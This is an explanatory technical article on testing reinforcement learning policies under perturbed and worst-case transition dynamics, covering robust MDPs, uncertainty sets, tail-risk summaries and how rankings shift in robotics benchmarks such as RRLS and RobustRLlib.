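# Evaluating reinforcement learning policies under perturbed and worst-case transition dynamics

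## What is measured when a policy is tested under several dynamics?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The resulting rule for picking an action in each situation is called a policy. People usually test a finished policy by running it many times in one environment, most often the simulator it learned in, and averaging the reward. That average depends on the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions. The dynamics may differ outside the simulator, where floors may be more slippery, loads heavier or parts more worn. Evaluation under perturbed dynamics repeats the test with the dynamics changed. Worst-case evaluation looks for the change, within stated limits, that lowers the policy's reward the most. The policy does not change during any of these tests.

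### Policies, transition models and return

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition model $P$ (also called a transition kernel). The transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions.

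One run of the policy, called an episode, produces a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$ The discounted return of the episode is the sum of these rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and gives early rewards more weight. We can also interpret $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process ends after each step, which Grand-Clément gives as an exercise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the process lasts ten steps on average.

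The basic quantity in evaluation is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under transition model $P$:

$$J(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The expectation is over the starting state, any random choices by the policy, and the transitions. $J$ takes both the policy and the transition model as arguments because a policy's expected return depends on the transition model. An ordinary benchmark score implicitly depends on one fixed transition model, usually the nominal model, which is the reference model and normally the one used in training.

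With a simulator, the tester estimates $J(\pi, P)$ by averaging the discounted returns of many episodes, each cut off after a finite number of steps. When the model is known and small, the tester can compute $J$ exactly without simulating. Let $v(s)$ be the expected discounted return starting from state $s$. Then $v(s)$ equals the expected reward of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the state that follows. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. It gives one linear equation per state, and solving these equations gives $J$.

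### A machine with two speeds

In this example, a machine is either working or broken. A working machine can run fast, earning 1 per step, or slow, earning 0.8. A broken machine earns nothing, and at each step the repair succeeds with probability 0.5. The episode starts with a working machine and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The policy "fast" always runs the machine fast and the policy "slow" always runs it slowly.

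Each transition model represents a different level of wear on the machine's parts: low, medium or high. At these three levels, the machine breaks with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step when running fast, and 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 when running slowly.

Write $r$ for the reward per working step, $b$ for the probability of breaking and $q$ for the probability of repair. The two Bellman equations are

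$$v(\text{working}) = r + \gamma\left[(1-b)\,v(\text{working}) + b\,v(\text{broken})\right]$$

$$v(\text{broken}) = \gamma\left[q\,v(\text{working}) + (1-q)\,v(\text{broken})\right]$$

The second one gives $v(\text{broken}) = \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma+\gamma q}\,v(\text{working})$, which with these numbers is about 0.82 times the value of a working machine. Putting that into the first and rearranging gives

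$$J = v(\text{working}) = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma+\gamma q}{1-\gamma+\gamma(b+q)} = 10r\cdot\frac{0.55}{0.55+0.9b}$$

The factor $10r$ is the return from a machine that never breaks, and the fraction is the share of that return that remains after accounting for breakdowns. For the fast policy under low wear, $J$ is $10 \times 0.55/0.64$, or 8.59. The same calculation gives the other five values.

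| Policy | Low wear | Medium wear | High wear | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.59 | 7.53 | 6.71 | 7.61 | 6.71 |
| Slow | 7.39 | 7.13 | 6.88 | 7.13 | 6.88 |

The fast policy does better on average, but the slow policy does better in the worst case. The figures contain no noise or calculation errors. The rankings differ because the two columns on the right measure different quantities.

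### Summaries over a set of models

The uncertainty set, written $\mathcal{P}$, is the set of transition models under which the tester wants to judge the policy. It can be a short list, like the three levels of wear, or a continuous range, such as every friction coefficient between two limits. Each policy has one return per model, so comparing policies requires some way to summarize these returns.

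**Model-average return** is the mean of $J(\pi, P)$ over a stated distribution or list of models. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018) uses a version for long-run average reward, taking the expectation of the policy's score under a fixed probability distribution over the uncertainty set. The result depends on the distribution chosen. In the machine example, the fast policy leads by 0.48 under equal weights. Even with low wear ruled out, the slow policy would have the higher average return only if high wear had a probability above about 71%. A model average differs from the return under an average model. The fast policy's mean breaking probability is 0.2, which gives a return of 7.53, while the mean of its three returns is 7.61.

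**Worst-case return** is the lowest return anywhere in the set:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P)$$

The worst-case return requires no probabilities over models, which is useful when no choice of probabilities can be justified, but it depends on which models are in the set. If high wear is removed, the fast policy has the higher worst-case return as well, 7.53 to 7.13. The worst model can also differ between policies, so comparing two worst-case returns may mean comparing the policies under different dynamics.

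Researchers often describe the minimum as the choice of an adversary, an imagined opponent who sees the policy and then picks the model. A static adversary fixes one model for the whole episode, as in the formula above. A dynamic adversary may change the model at every step or keep it fixed, so it can push the return at least as low as a static one can. For a fixed policy, both adversaries reach the same minimum return when the set of models is rectangular, meaning that the adversary may choose the transitions of each state independently of the others.

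**A lower quantile or lower-tail mean** lies between the average and the minimum. The quantile is also called value at risk (VaR). *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the 5% quantile as the return that the policy reaches or exceeds under 95% of the transition models. In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), a quantile level of 0 corresponds to the worst case and 0.5 to the median.

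A quantile does not account for how far returns fall below it. A policy whose return is slightly below the threshold in the remaining 5% of models gets the same score as one that fails completely there. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this objection and instead uses the lower-tail mean, usually called conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is the mean of $J(\pi, P)$ over the worst share of the models, so it is never higher than the quantile at the same level. Papers disagree about whether $\alpha$ is the share inside or outside the tail, so a reader has to check which.

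With three equally likely models, the mean over the worst third is the worst case, and slow scores higher. Over the worst two thirds, fast scores higher, 7.12 to 7.00. A tail summary therefore means little without its level, and with only three models there are few levels to choose from.

The same reversal seen in the toy machine also occurs with trained policies. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, a benchmark suite of simulated robots, tested policies over a grid of body masses and friction values. One training method, domain randomization, draws new dynamics for every training episode, so it aims at good average performance. Another, M2TD3, trains the policy against an adversary that searches for harmful dynamics. The scores are scaled so that M2TD3 gets 1 and TD3, a standard method trained only on the nominal model, gets 0. On the four-legged Ant robot, domain randomization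 scored 1.65 on average but 0.06 in the worst case, barely better than TD3. Both gaps from M2TD3 are several times the reported spreads. The reversal did not occur on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where domain randomization was well ahead on average and about level in the worst case (1.07 against 1).

### Where the worst-case criterion comes from

The usual references for robust Markov decision processes, the theory of decisions under a set of transition models, are Iyengar (2005), in *Mathematics of Operations Research*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both start from the concern that analysts estimate transition probabilities from limited data, and a policy that is optimal for the estimate can do badly if the estimate is somewhat off. An earlier technical report, Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming*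 (2002), therefore defined the value of a policy as its minimum expected reward over all the transition probabilities consistent with the set. Grand-Clément traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Most of this literature is about finding the best policy for the worst case. Testing a given policy is the inner half of that problem, finding the worst case for a fixed policy, and a short companion paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gives a separate recursion for it.

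### Three sources of randomness

Equations gave the machine's returns exactly. In most real tests the numbers come from simulation, and they vary for three separate reasons.

The first is the episode, because chance decides when the machine breaks even if the policy and the transition model are fixed. Under high wear, a single episode of the fast policy can return anything from 1 (the machine breaks at once and the repair never succeeds) to 10 (it never breaks). The standard deviation of the return is about 1.2 for the fast policy and 0.85 for the slow one, while their expected returns differ by only 0.17, so one episode of each would give almost no evidence about which is better. Running more episodes reduces this error, but only for the transition model used in those episodes.

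The second source of variation is the model. If the tester draws transition models at random from the uncertainty set, the average and minimum results depend on which models are drawn. Running a million episodes in each drawn model still leaves the other models untested. Unlike variation between episodes, which is mostly a nuisance to average away, variation between models is what the test is supposed to measure.

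The third is the training seed, the number that sets the random choices in one training run. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) explains that runs of the same algorithm differ because the networks start from different random weights and each learner then sees a different stream of data. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 30 seeds for each combination of method and environment, on the grounds that different seeds can give completely different learning curves.

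Separating these sources of variation takes some care. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot-arm policies trained on demonstrations, compared the spread between seeds with the spread between repeated tests of the same saved policy. Two seeds of Diffusion Policy, one of the methods tested, behaved much alike up to the first grasp, which both usually missed. One then recovered and reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes, while the other did so in 2 of 20. Diffusion Policy also varied the most when the same saved policy was tested again. Two seeds at each amount of training data were too few to establish whether a dip in its results at 100 demonstrations was real.

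The summaries from the previous part apply to any of the three sources. This often causes confusion, so "CVaR of the return" is incomplete unless the writer says what varied. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) compute CVaR across the episodes of a fixed policy and across training runs, neither of which is CVaR across transition models. A policy can have a poor lower tail over episodes because of occasional bad luck under the nominal model and still perform well when the dynamics change.

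### Judging a policy and judging an algorithm

Patterson and colleagues compare a single learning agent to one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with its settings fixed to a subspecies of rat. By this analogy, one agent is not enough to describe an algorithm, just as one rat is not enough to describe a subspecies.

A robustness test can assess a single policy or the method that trained it. An engineer about to install a particular controller only needs to know how that controller behaves, so the effort should go into models and episodes rather than other seeds. A researcher who says that one training method yields more robust policies than another is making a claim about all the policies the methods might produce, and needs several seeds of each. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) follows the usual design for comparing methods.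 It uses five training seeds and averages each resulting policy's results over 20 episodes in environments with altered friction, mass and similar parameters.

An algorithm's worst-case score depends on whether returns are averaged over training seeds before or after taking the worst case over models. Suppose one seed yields a policy that returns 8 under model A and 4 under model B, and another seed yields the reverse. Averaging over seeds first gives 6 under both models, so the worst case is 6. Taking each policy's worst case first gives 4 for both policies, so the mean is 4. The second figure is the right one for anyone who will deploy a single policy, because neither policy guarantees 6.

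### Discounted and undiscounted scores

Theory almost always concerns discounted return, but many benchmark tables use a different measure. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) points out that researchers using the Atari game benchmark report the plain sum of rewards per episode, although they train agents on a discounted objective. The two measures can differ greatly in long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives a thousand steps from now adds only about 0.00004 to the discounted return (*Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, 2022), but it adds 1 to the undiscounted sum.

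A policy's score can reasonably be discounted or undiscounted, and Patterson and colleagues suggest choosing based on where the discount comes from. If the discount is part of the problem because later rewards are worth less, the score should include it. If the designer added it only to improve learning, it is a setting of the algorithm, and the score should be undiscounted.

The choice of discount factor can change which policy wins a worst-case comparison. In the machine example, slow beats fast under high wear only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.83. At $\gamma = 0.8$, fast scores 3.57 and slow 3.53, so fast wins under all three models, and the average and worst case no longer favor different policies. Without discounting, over a thousand steps, slow leads under high wear by roughly 667 to 625. A small $\gamma$ favors fast because the machine starts out working and most of the weight falls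 on the steps before the first breakdown. Castro recommends that papers state the training and evaluation discount factors separately and use the same evaluation factor for every algorithm in a comparison.

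## Which transition models should a policy be tested on, and does the choice change the ranking?

In the machine example, the slow policy had the better worst case over three levels of wear. Suppose instead that wear can take any value between low and high, and both breaking probabilities rise linearly with wear. The two policies then earn the same return 84% of the way from low to high. A tester would correctly report that the fast policy has the better worst case if the range ended at 80%, and that the slow policy does if it ended at 90%.

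Testers build sets of transition models in several ways, and each way leaves some kinds of change out.

### Varying the parameters of a simulator

A physics simulator takes masses, friction coefficients and similar numbers as settings. The simplest test set varies a few of these, each over its own range, and runs the policy on every combination of evenly spaced values, called a mesh. Zouitine and colleagues do this in RRLS for robots simulated in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. According to the code page of SuReLI, the research group that maintains RRLS, the default mesh splits each range into ten, so one parameter yields 10 models and three yield 1,000.

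A mesh of parameter values is easy to reproduce and tests every policy on the same models. But it can miss a narrow dip in performance between two mesh points, and its size grows exponentially with the number of parameters. RRLS allows changes to thirteen masses on the Ant robot. Ten values of each would make $10^{13}$ models, so the largest default set varies only the torso and the two front legs. Users can change the number of mesh points, so papers should report the mesh size with any worst-case score on RRLS.

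Random draws avoid the explosion in the number of models, because the tester decides how many to draw however many parameters vary. But the tester has to choose a distribution. The benchmark *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) includes a simulated pushing arm whose link masses range from 0.03 to 32 times normal. It draws the masses on a logarithmic scale, so about half the arms are lighter than normal and half heavier. Uniform draws from the same range would make 97% of them heavier. The choice of distribution doesn't change a policy's true worst case over the range, but it does change the policy's average performance and the chance of drawing a model close to the worst one.

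### Forces and changes within an episode

Another kind of test pushes the robot instead of changing its body. RRLS also has sets for this, with up to six force components between −3 and 3 acting on the torso and limbs. Chen and colleagues push the torso of Hopper, a one-legged robot, with 60 newtons for 12 steps out of every 250, in a random direction each time. Pushes test recovery from a brief disturbance, so a policy that handles them well may still fail when the robot's torso is permanently heavier.

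Parameters can also drift during an episode. Chen and colleagues test Hopper with its motors held at 80% strength, with the strength falling gradually from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps, and with it cycling between 80% and 120% every 500 steps. The first test uses a single transition model. In the other two, the transition probabilities change over time, so a dynamic adversary could produce them but a static one could not, unless the state includes the time step.

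RRLS includes a test against dynamic adversaries, in which each policy plays ten episodes against the adversary it trained with. On HalfCheetah, the policy trained with NR-MDP scored about 10,990, and the one trained with RARL scored about −74. RARL's adversary applies forces, whereas NR-MDP's blends its own action into the policy's, so Zouitine and colleagues warn against reading the gap as a ranking.

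### Which disturbances change the transition model?

Robustness benchmarks often mix changes in the dynamics with other disturbances. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes more than sixty tasks and can disturb the state or reward the policy observes, the action it takes, or the environment itself. The disturbance may be random noise, an adversary's choice, a change in the robot's build, or an outside event such as wind. Only some of these disturbances belong in an uncertainty set of transition models.

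Noise on actions does. If the policy chooses $a$ and the robot executes $\tilde a$ with probability $D(\tilde a \mid s,a)$, the policy in effect faces the transition model

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} D(\tilde a \mid s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,\tilde a)$$

Noise on observations changes the policy instead. If the policy sees $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s)$ when the true state is $s$, it behaves like a policy $\pi'(a \mid s) = \sum_o O(o \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid o)$ in the original dynamics. Both formulas assume the noise is drawn independently at each step. With a delay, the next state depends on an earlier action, so a single transition model can describe the dynamics only if the state includes the actions still waiting to run.

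Noise on the reward signal does not change how a frozen policy acts. Chen and colleagues therefore test the learning algorithm, by applying reward disturbances during training and then evaluating the resulting policy under nominal conditions.

It also matters whether the disturbance is present during training. Gu and colleagues distinguish in-training evaluation, where the disturbance is active during both learning and testing, from post-training evaluation, where it appears only in the test. They tested two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, both ways on HalfCheetah, and performance fell faster in post-training evaluation. They gave the robust algorithms in-training tests, which measure how well the algorithms learn under disturbance but not how their policies perform under dynamics absent from training. The usual score in Robust-Gymnasium is the return in the deployment environment, not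 the minimum over a set of transition models.

### Balls around a nominal model

When the number of states is finite, the transition model is a table of probabilities, so the tester can skip physical parameters and allow any table within some distance of the nominal one. Three distances are common, and each compares the next-state probabilities $P(s')$ with the nominal ones $P_0(s')$ for a given state and action.

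- Total variation is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |P(s') - P_0(s')|$, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is $\sum_{s'} P(s') \log \frac{P(s')}{P_0(s')}$. It is infinite if $P$ allows a transition that $P_0$ rules out, so a KL ball can only reweight transitions that already happen.
- Wasserstein distance is the cheapest way to move the probability, where the cost is the amount moved times how far it goes. It requires a sensible distance between states.

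These distances differ greatly for simulated robots. A physics simulator usually computes a single next state. If a change in friction moves that state by a millimeter, the total variation distance is 1, the highest possible, and the KL divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is one millimeter. Total variation and KL balls therefore suit models with a modest number of states and random transitions, but they describe small physical changes in a deterministic simulator poorly.

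Using a ball can also reverse a ranking, as in the machine example. With low wear as the nominal model, high wear raises the fast machine's breaking probability from 0.1 to 0.3, a total variation distance of 0.2. A ball of radius 0.2 for every state and action therefore contains all three levels of wear. Here are the worst-case returns over the wear range, over that ball, and over the smallest KL ball that contains high wear.

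| Set of models | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Wear from low to high | 6.71 | 6.88 |
| Total variation ball, radius 0.2 | 5.78 | 4.97 |
| KL ball, radius 0.154 | 5.32 | 4.96 |

The slow policy has the better worst case over the wear range, but not in either ball. It does better under wear because wear hurts a fast machine more than a slow one. The ball doesn't include this difference, so the slow machine's breaking probability can also rise by 0.2, from 0.05 to 0.25, although even high wear only brings it to 0.1. The chance of repair can also fall from 0.5 to 0.3. In this example, the fast policy has the better worst case in a total variation ball of any radius. Testing on the larger set would therefore lead the tester to choose the policy that does worse on a worn machine, even though a larger set is sometimes described as a more cautious test.

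Some testers draw random models near the nominal one instead. A simple way is to set $P = (1-\varepsilon)P_0 + \varepsilon R$, where $R$ is a randomly generated transition model, which keeps $P$ within $\varepsilon$ of $P_0$ in total variation. However, random errors rarely all hurt the policy at once. If a policy passes through 20 states and each state's transitions are drawn independently, all 20 draws will be among the worst tenth for their states only once in $10^{20}$ models on average. Such a test therefore gives a fair picture of how the policy performs under typical modeling errors, but almost no information about how it performs under the worst model in the ball.

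### Setting the range or the radius

When the nominal model is estimated from data, the amount of data can set the radius. Grand-Clément and Kroer (2020), in *Scalable First-Order Methods for Robust MDPs*, note that KL sets arise as approximate confidence regions for transition probabilities estimated from past data. For a probability with two outcomes and $n$ observations, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% region with a KL radius of about $1.92/n$. If the machine runs fast for 100 steps and breaks in 10% of them, the region extends to a breaking probability of about 0.16. With 1,000 steps and the same breakdown rate, it extends to 0.12. The radius of 0.154 in the table would correspond to about a dozen observations.

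This kind of confidence region covers only estimation error. If the data were logged on a new machine and the policy is deployed on a worn one, more data from the new machine will shrink the region and leave the worn machine's true model further outside it.

The exact form of the constraint matters too. Grand-Clément and Kroer limit the sum of the KL divergences over all actions in a state. Against a fixed policy that always picks the same action in a given state, this is no stricter than a separate limit for each action, because the adversary can use the whole allowance on that one action.

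Where no such data exist, the choice depends largely on convention or tuning. RFQI, a training method in RobustRLlib, protects against a total variation ball, with the radius set to 0.5 on two tasks and 0.3 on the other four. By the definition above, even a radius of 0.3 lets an adversary redirect 30% of the probability at every step.

RRLS takes its parameter ranges from earlier papers on M2TD3 and RARL, and some of them are lopsided. The nominal mass of Ant's front left leg is 0.04, but the range runs from 0.01 to 3, which is 75 times the nominal mass. About 97% of that range lies above 0.1, so an average over a uniform mesh mostly covers robots for which that leg is far heavier than nominal. Hopper's nominal torso mass is 3.53, but the range stops at 3, so the uncertainty set excludes the nominal model.

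A test range also has to be compared with the range used in training. For the three walking and running robots in RobustRLlib, domain randomization trains with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal. The mildest test level uses exactly 0.9 and 1.1, the limits of that training range. Chen and colleagues more clearly separate test conditions by where they fall relative to the training ranges. Of their 31 conditions for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, six are inside the reference training ranges, eighteen are on the boundary, five are beyond it, and two are nominal. For example, friction in training goes from 0.2 to 1.1, and one test outside that range sets it to 0.1.

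Range can even determine which kind of disturbance looks most dangerous. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPiano*, test simulated robot hands that play the piano, with low, medium and high levels of six disturbances. Errors in the actions and in the hands' starting position hurt a PPO policy most, while gravity and friction were generally milder. But the high level for gravity is a change of 1.5 m/s², about 15% of Earth's gravity, and the top level in RobustRLlib is 40%. The order might well change with wider limits on gravity. (The starting position, strictly speaking, alters the distribution over first states and not the transition model.)

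The shape of the noise causes a similar problem. In OmniPiano, a level is the standard deviation for Gaussian noise but the half-width for uniform noise, so at the same nominal level, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation about 1.7 times that of the uniform noise.

### Rankings that reverse in RRLS

Zouitine and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds and ran five episodes per seed in every model of the three-parameter sets, which is 5,000 episodes per policy with the default mesh. The previous section gave two of the scaled results, and the table below gives the raw returns for all five tasks, with the average over the mesh first and the worst case second. In HumanoidStandup, a humanoid has to get up from the floor, and Walker is a two-legged robot.

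| Task | TD3 | RARL | M2TD3 | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,600 / −124 | 4,651 / 960 | 5,577 / 2,323 | 7,501 / 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,351 / −546 | 207 / −212 | 4,001 / 2,032 | 6,170 / 2,211 |
| Hopper | 733 / 69 | 276 / 170 | 1,193 / 274 | 1,688 / 245 |
| HumanoidStandup | 100,533 / 64,577 | 104,765 / 67,822 | 109,598 / 71,901 | 110,940 / 64,887 |
| Walker | 2,965 / 114 | 2,493 / 360 | 4,311 / 2,214 | 4,611 / 1,318 |

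Domain randomization has the highest average score on all five tasks, but M2TD3 has the highest worst-case score on four of them. This change in ranking is clearest on Ant. On Hopper and HumanoidStandup, the gap between the two methods' worst-case scores is smaller than the spread between seeds.

The ranking of RARL and TD3 also depends on whether they are compared by worst case or by average. RARL has the better worst case on every task, but its average is lower on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. On HalfCheetah, RARL is about 330 higher than TD3 in the worst case and more than 2,100 lower on average, so a user would have reason to prefer it there only if they thought a model close to the worst one was quite likely. RARL has the better average on HumanoidStandup and Ant, although the paper's discussion lists HumanoidStandup as the only such task.

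These reversals are less surprising given how the methods train. The average score is taken uniformly over the set that domain randomization trained on, so it measures what that method optimized. M2TD3 has the same advantage in the worst-case column. TD3 trained on the nominal model and has neither advantage, and on Ant that model is in a corner of the set. The results are therefore weak evidence of how any of these methods would handle dynamics outside the ranges they trained on.

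### A wider set of shifts: RobustRLlib

RobustRLlib covers more methods and more kinds of change. It has 17 robust algorithms, 6 standard ones, and 273 perturbation configurations, each a specific disturbance at a specific strength. The main protocol uses five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition, paired so that every policy faces the same evaluation seed. The largest part runs 20 of the algorithms on 220 configurations that change one factor at a time, sorted into four levels from mild to severe.

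Under the mildest changes, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert. Under the most severe changes, both groups scored lower and the lead shrank to 5.1 points. The measured benefit of the robust methods would therefore be about twice as large in a test that used only the mildest changes as in one that used only the most severe.

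Two features of the design affect how to interpret these figures. First, it orders the levels by arithmetic distance from the nominal value, which does not always match difficulty. For a robot arm that reaches for targets, level three cuts motor strength to a tenth and level four doubles it, although doubling is a much smaller change as a ratio. Second, the three methods that train on futures generated by a learned model of the dynamics beat the pool of standard methods by 9.8 points, but most of that lead came from building on IQL, a good standard algorithm. They beat IQL itself by only 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9.

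Chen and colleagues also tested whether methods do best against the disturbance they were designed for, and found that this was only partly true. Domain randomization, which targets the dynamics, did best on changed dynamics but also on delays. ATLA-SA-PPO, which targets corrupted observations, did best on those but also on disturbed actions. Among the methods that learn from fixed datasets, the leader changed from one kind of disturbance to the next. Knowing what a method was designed for is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the relevant models. This part of the benchmark consists of 22 settings on a single robot, Hopper, run once for each group of methods, so the winners may not carry over to other tasks. ATLA-SA-PPO also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

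Changing one factor at a time misses the effects of combinations. When Chen and colleagues changed dynamics, actions and delay together in Hopper, the two strongest methods fell below half of their nominal scores, and the combination was worse than any of the changes alone. The same happened on the pushing arm. RRLS has a smaller scope, but its full mesh over three parameters has the advantage of including joint changes.

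### What scaling and averaging can hide

Returns on different tasks have different units, so benchmarks rescale them before averaging. RRLS computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}|}$$

separately for the average and for the worst case. By construction M2TD3 gets 1 in both tables. Its actual return on Hopper drops from 1,193 on average to 274 in the worst case, and nothing in the scaled scores reveals that. Domain randomization's worst-case score of 0.86 on Hopper also looks respectable until one sees that it stands for 245, against an average of 1,688.

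Dividing by the gap between two methods also makes the scores hard to compare across tasks. On HumanoidStandup, NR-MDP's worst-case return is 25% below TD3's, and its score is −2.22. On Walker, its return is 16 against TD3's 114, yet its score is −0.04, nearly a tie. Its average score over five tasks is −0.58, but it would be about −0.18 without HumanoidStandup.

RobustRLlib uses fixed reference points for each task:

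$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean return over the evaluation episodes, and the references are the same for every method and disturbance. Within one task, this scaling cannot change a ranking or hide a drop from average to worst case. When scores are combined across tasks, the references act as weights. One point equals about 33 units of return on Hopper and 124 on HalfCheetah, so a benchmark with other reference values could rank the same methods differently.

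Averaging over disturbances hides more than scaling does. The main RobustRLlib score averages the settings of each factor, then the factors of each task, then the tasks. Hopper has three factors with eight settings each and is one of six tasks for methods that learn by interacting with the environment. If a policy scored 0 at one Hopper setting and 100 everywhere else, its overall score would be only $100/(8 \times 3 \times 6)$, or about 0.7 points, below 100. Splitting the results by severity helps a little, but the score at each level is still an average. A table meant to inform a worst-case judgment should include the lowest unscaled return for each task and the setting that produced it.

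A policy's return sometimes stays high even when a perturbation makes its behavior worse. Xu and colleagues added noise to the observations of piano-playing policies trained with the IPPO algorithm. The reward stayed close to its normal level, while the F1 score, which penalizes wrong and missed keys, fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. The reward also gives credit for moving fingers toward the right keys, so it can stay high when the notes are wrong. In a drawer-opening task in RobustRLlib, two methods each opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes under shifted conditions, but one stayed within its limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other never did.

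### Perturbed simulators and real robots

A perturbed simulator is useful for choosing a policy if policies that rank higher in it also rank higher on the physical machine. The results above all come from simulation, and Xu and colleagues caution that theirs may not carry over to real robots.

RobustRLlib has one direct link to hardware, a task in which a two-armed robot inserts a battery into a computer mouse, controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Logs from the real robot showed a delay of 83 milliseconds between command and execution, and noise of 0.020 radians in the commands. Both values match the second of the four test levels, so for these two factors the mildest level is easier than the real robot's conditions and the upper two are harder. A range that brackets measured values has a better basis than one built from round percentages. Chen and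 colleagues also borrowed several ranges for Hopper and the G1 from OmniH2O, a system for transferring humanoid control from simulation to real robots. Hopper is very different from a humanoid, so the borrowed values are at best a rough guide for it.

Matching the size of a disturbance is a weaker check than matching the results. In the battery task, the policy's score came from a simulator and measured how closely the joints followed a recorded demonstration. The task also involved only one policy, so it provides no ranking to compare with one from the real robot.

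## How is the worst-case return computed when the models are known?

If the uncertainty set is a finite list of models, the tester can solve the Bellman equations for each model and take the lowest return. Each solution takes on the order of $S^3$ arithmetic operations for $S$ states, so a thousand models with a few hundred states each are manageable.

Finding the best policy for such a list is much harder than testing a fixed one. Grand-Clément notes that the problem is NP-hard even with only two models, whether "best" means the highest worst case or the highest average. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would also solve a large family of other problems with no known fast method. Part of the difficulty, which doesn't arise when testing a fixed policy, is that the best policy may need to use early observations to identify the model.

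A list of models can miss the worst one if the true dynamics may lie between its entries. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a robot moves between a left room and a right room, starts in the left one, and earns 1 for each step in which it stays in the same room. Under one model it always goes to the left room, and under the other it always goes to the right room. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 10 and 9. If the robot instead goes to the left room with probability 0.47 at every step, the return is only 4.99. This is the worst-case return if every mixture of the two models is possible, and evaluating only the two original models would miss it.

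A continuous set contains infinitely many models, so the tester cannot try them all. An efficient way to compute the worst-case return exists when the set is rectangular.

### Rectangular sets

A set of models is **(s,a)-rectangular** if the adversary can choose the row of next-state probabilities for each state and action separately from all the other rows:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

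Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of allowed rows for state $s$ and action $a$. A set is **s-rectangular** if the adversary can choose separately for each state, but the rows for different actions in one state may depend on each other:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{P}_{s}$$

Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. A set is s-rectangular if, for any two models in it, every model that follows the first in some states and the second in the others is also in the set.

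A ball with its own radius for each state and action is (s,a)-rectangular. The range of wear levels in the machine example is not, because wear raises both breaking probabilities of a working machine together, so the adversary can't choose them separately. The range is still s-rectangular because wear doesn't affect the repair probability.

The difference between the two types matters when a policy randomizes. Suppose a policy picks each of two actions half the time, and the best and worst next states differ in value by 8. If the adversary can shift 0.2 of the probability for each action, it can lower the expected next value by 1.6. If the two shifts can total at most 0.2, it can lower the expected next value by only 0.8.

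### The adversary's decision problem

For an s-rectangular set, the worst-case values of a fixed policy satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P_s(s' \mid a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum in front. Grand-Clément explains it as a Markov decision process in which the adversary makes the decisions. The states are the same, and the adversary's action in state $s$ is to choose the transition probabilities $P_s$ from $\mathcal{P}_s$. The policy is part of the environment, and the adversary earns the negative of the policy's reward. A complete plan for the adversary is one choice of $P_s$ per state, which is one transition model from the set.

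Standard methods for decision processes therefore apply. The simplest is value iteration:

1. Start with any value for each state, such as zero.
2. In each state, find the allowed transition probabilities that make the expected reward plus discounted next value as low as possible.
3. Use these lowest numbers as the new state values.
4. Repeat until the values barely change, then average them over the starting distribution.

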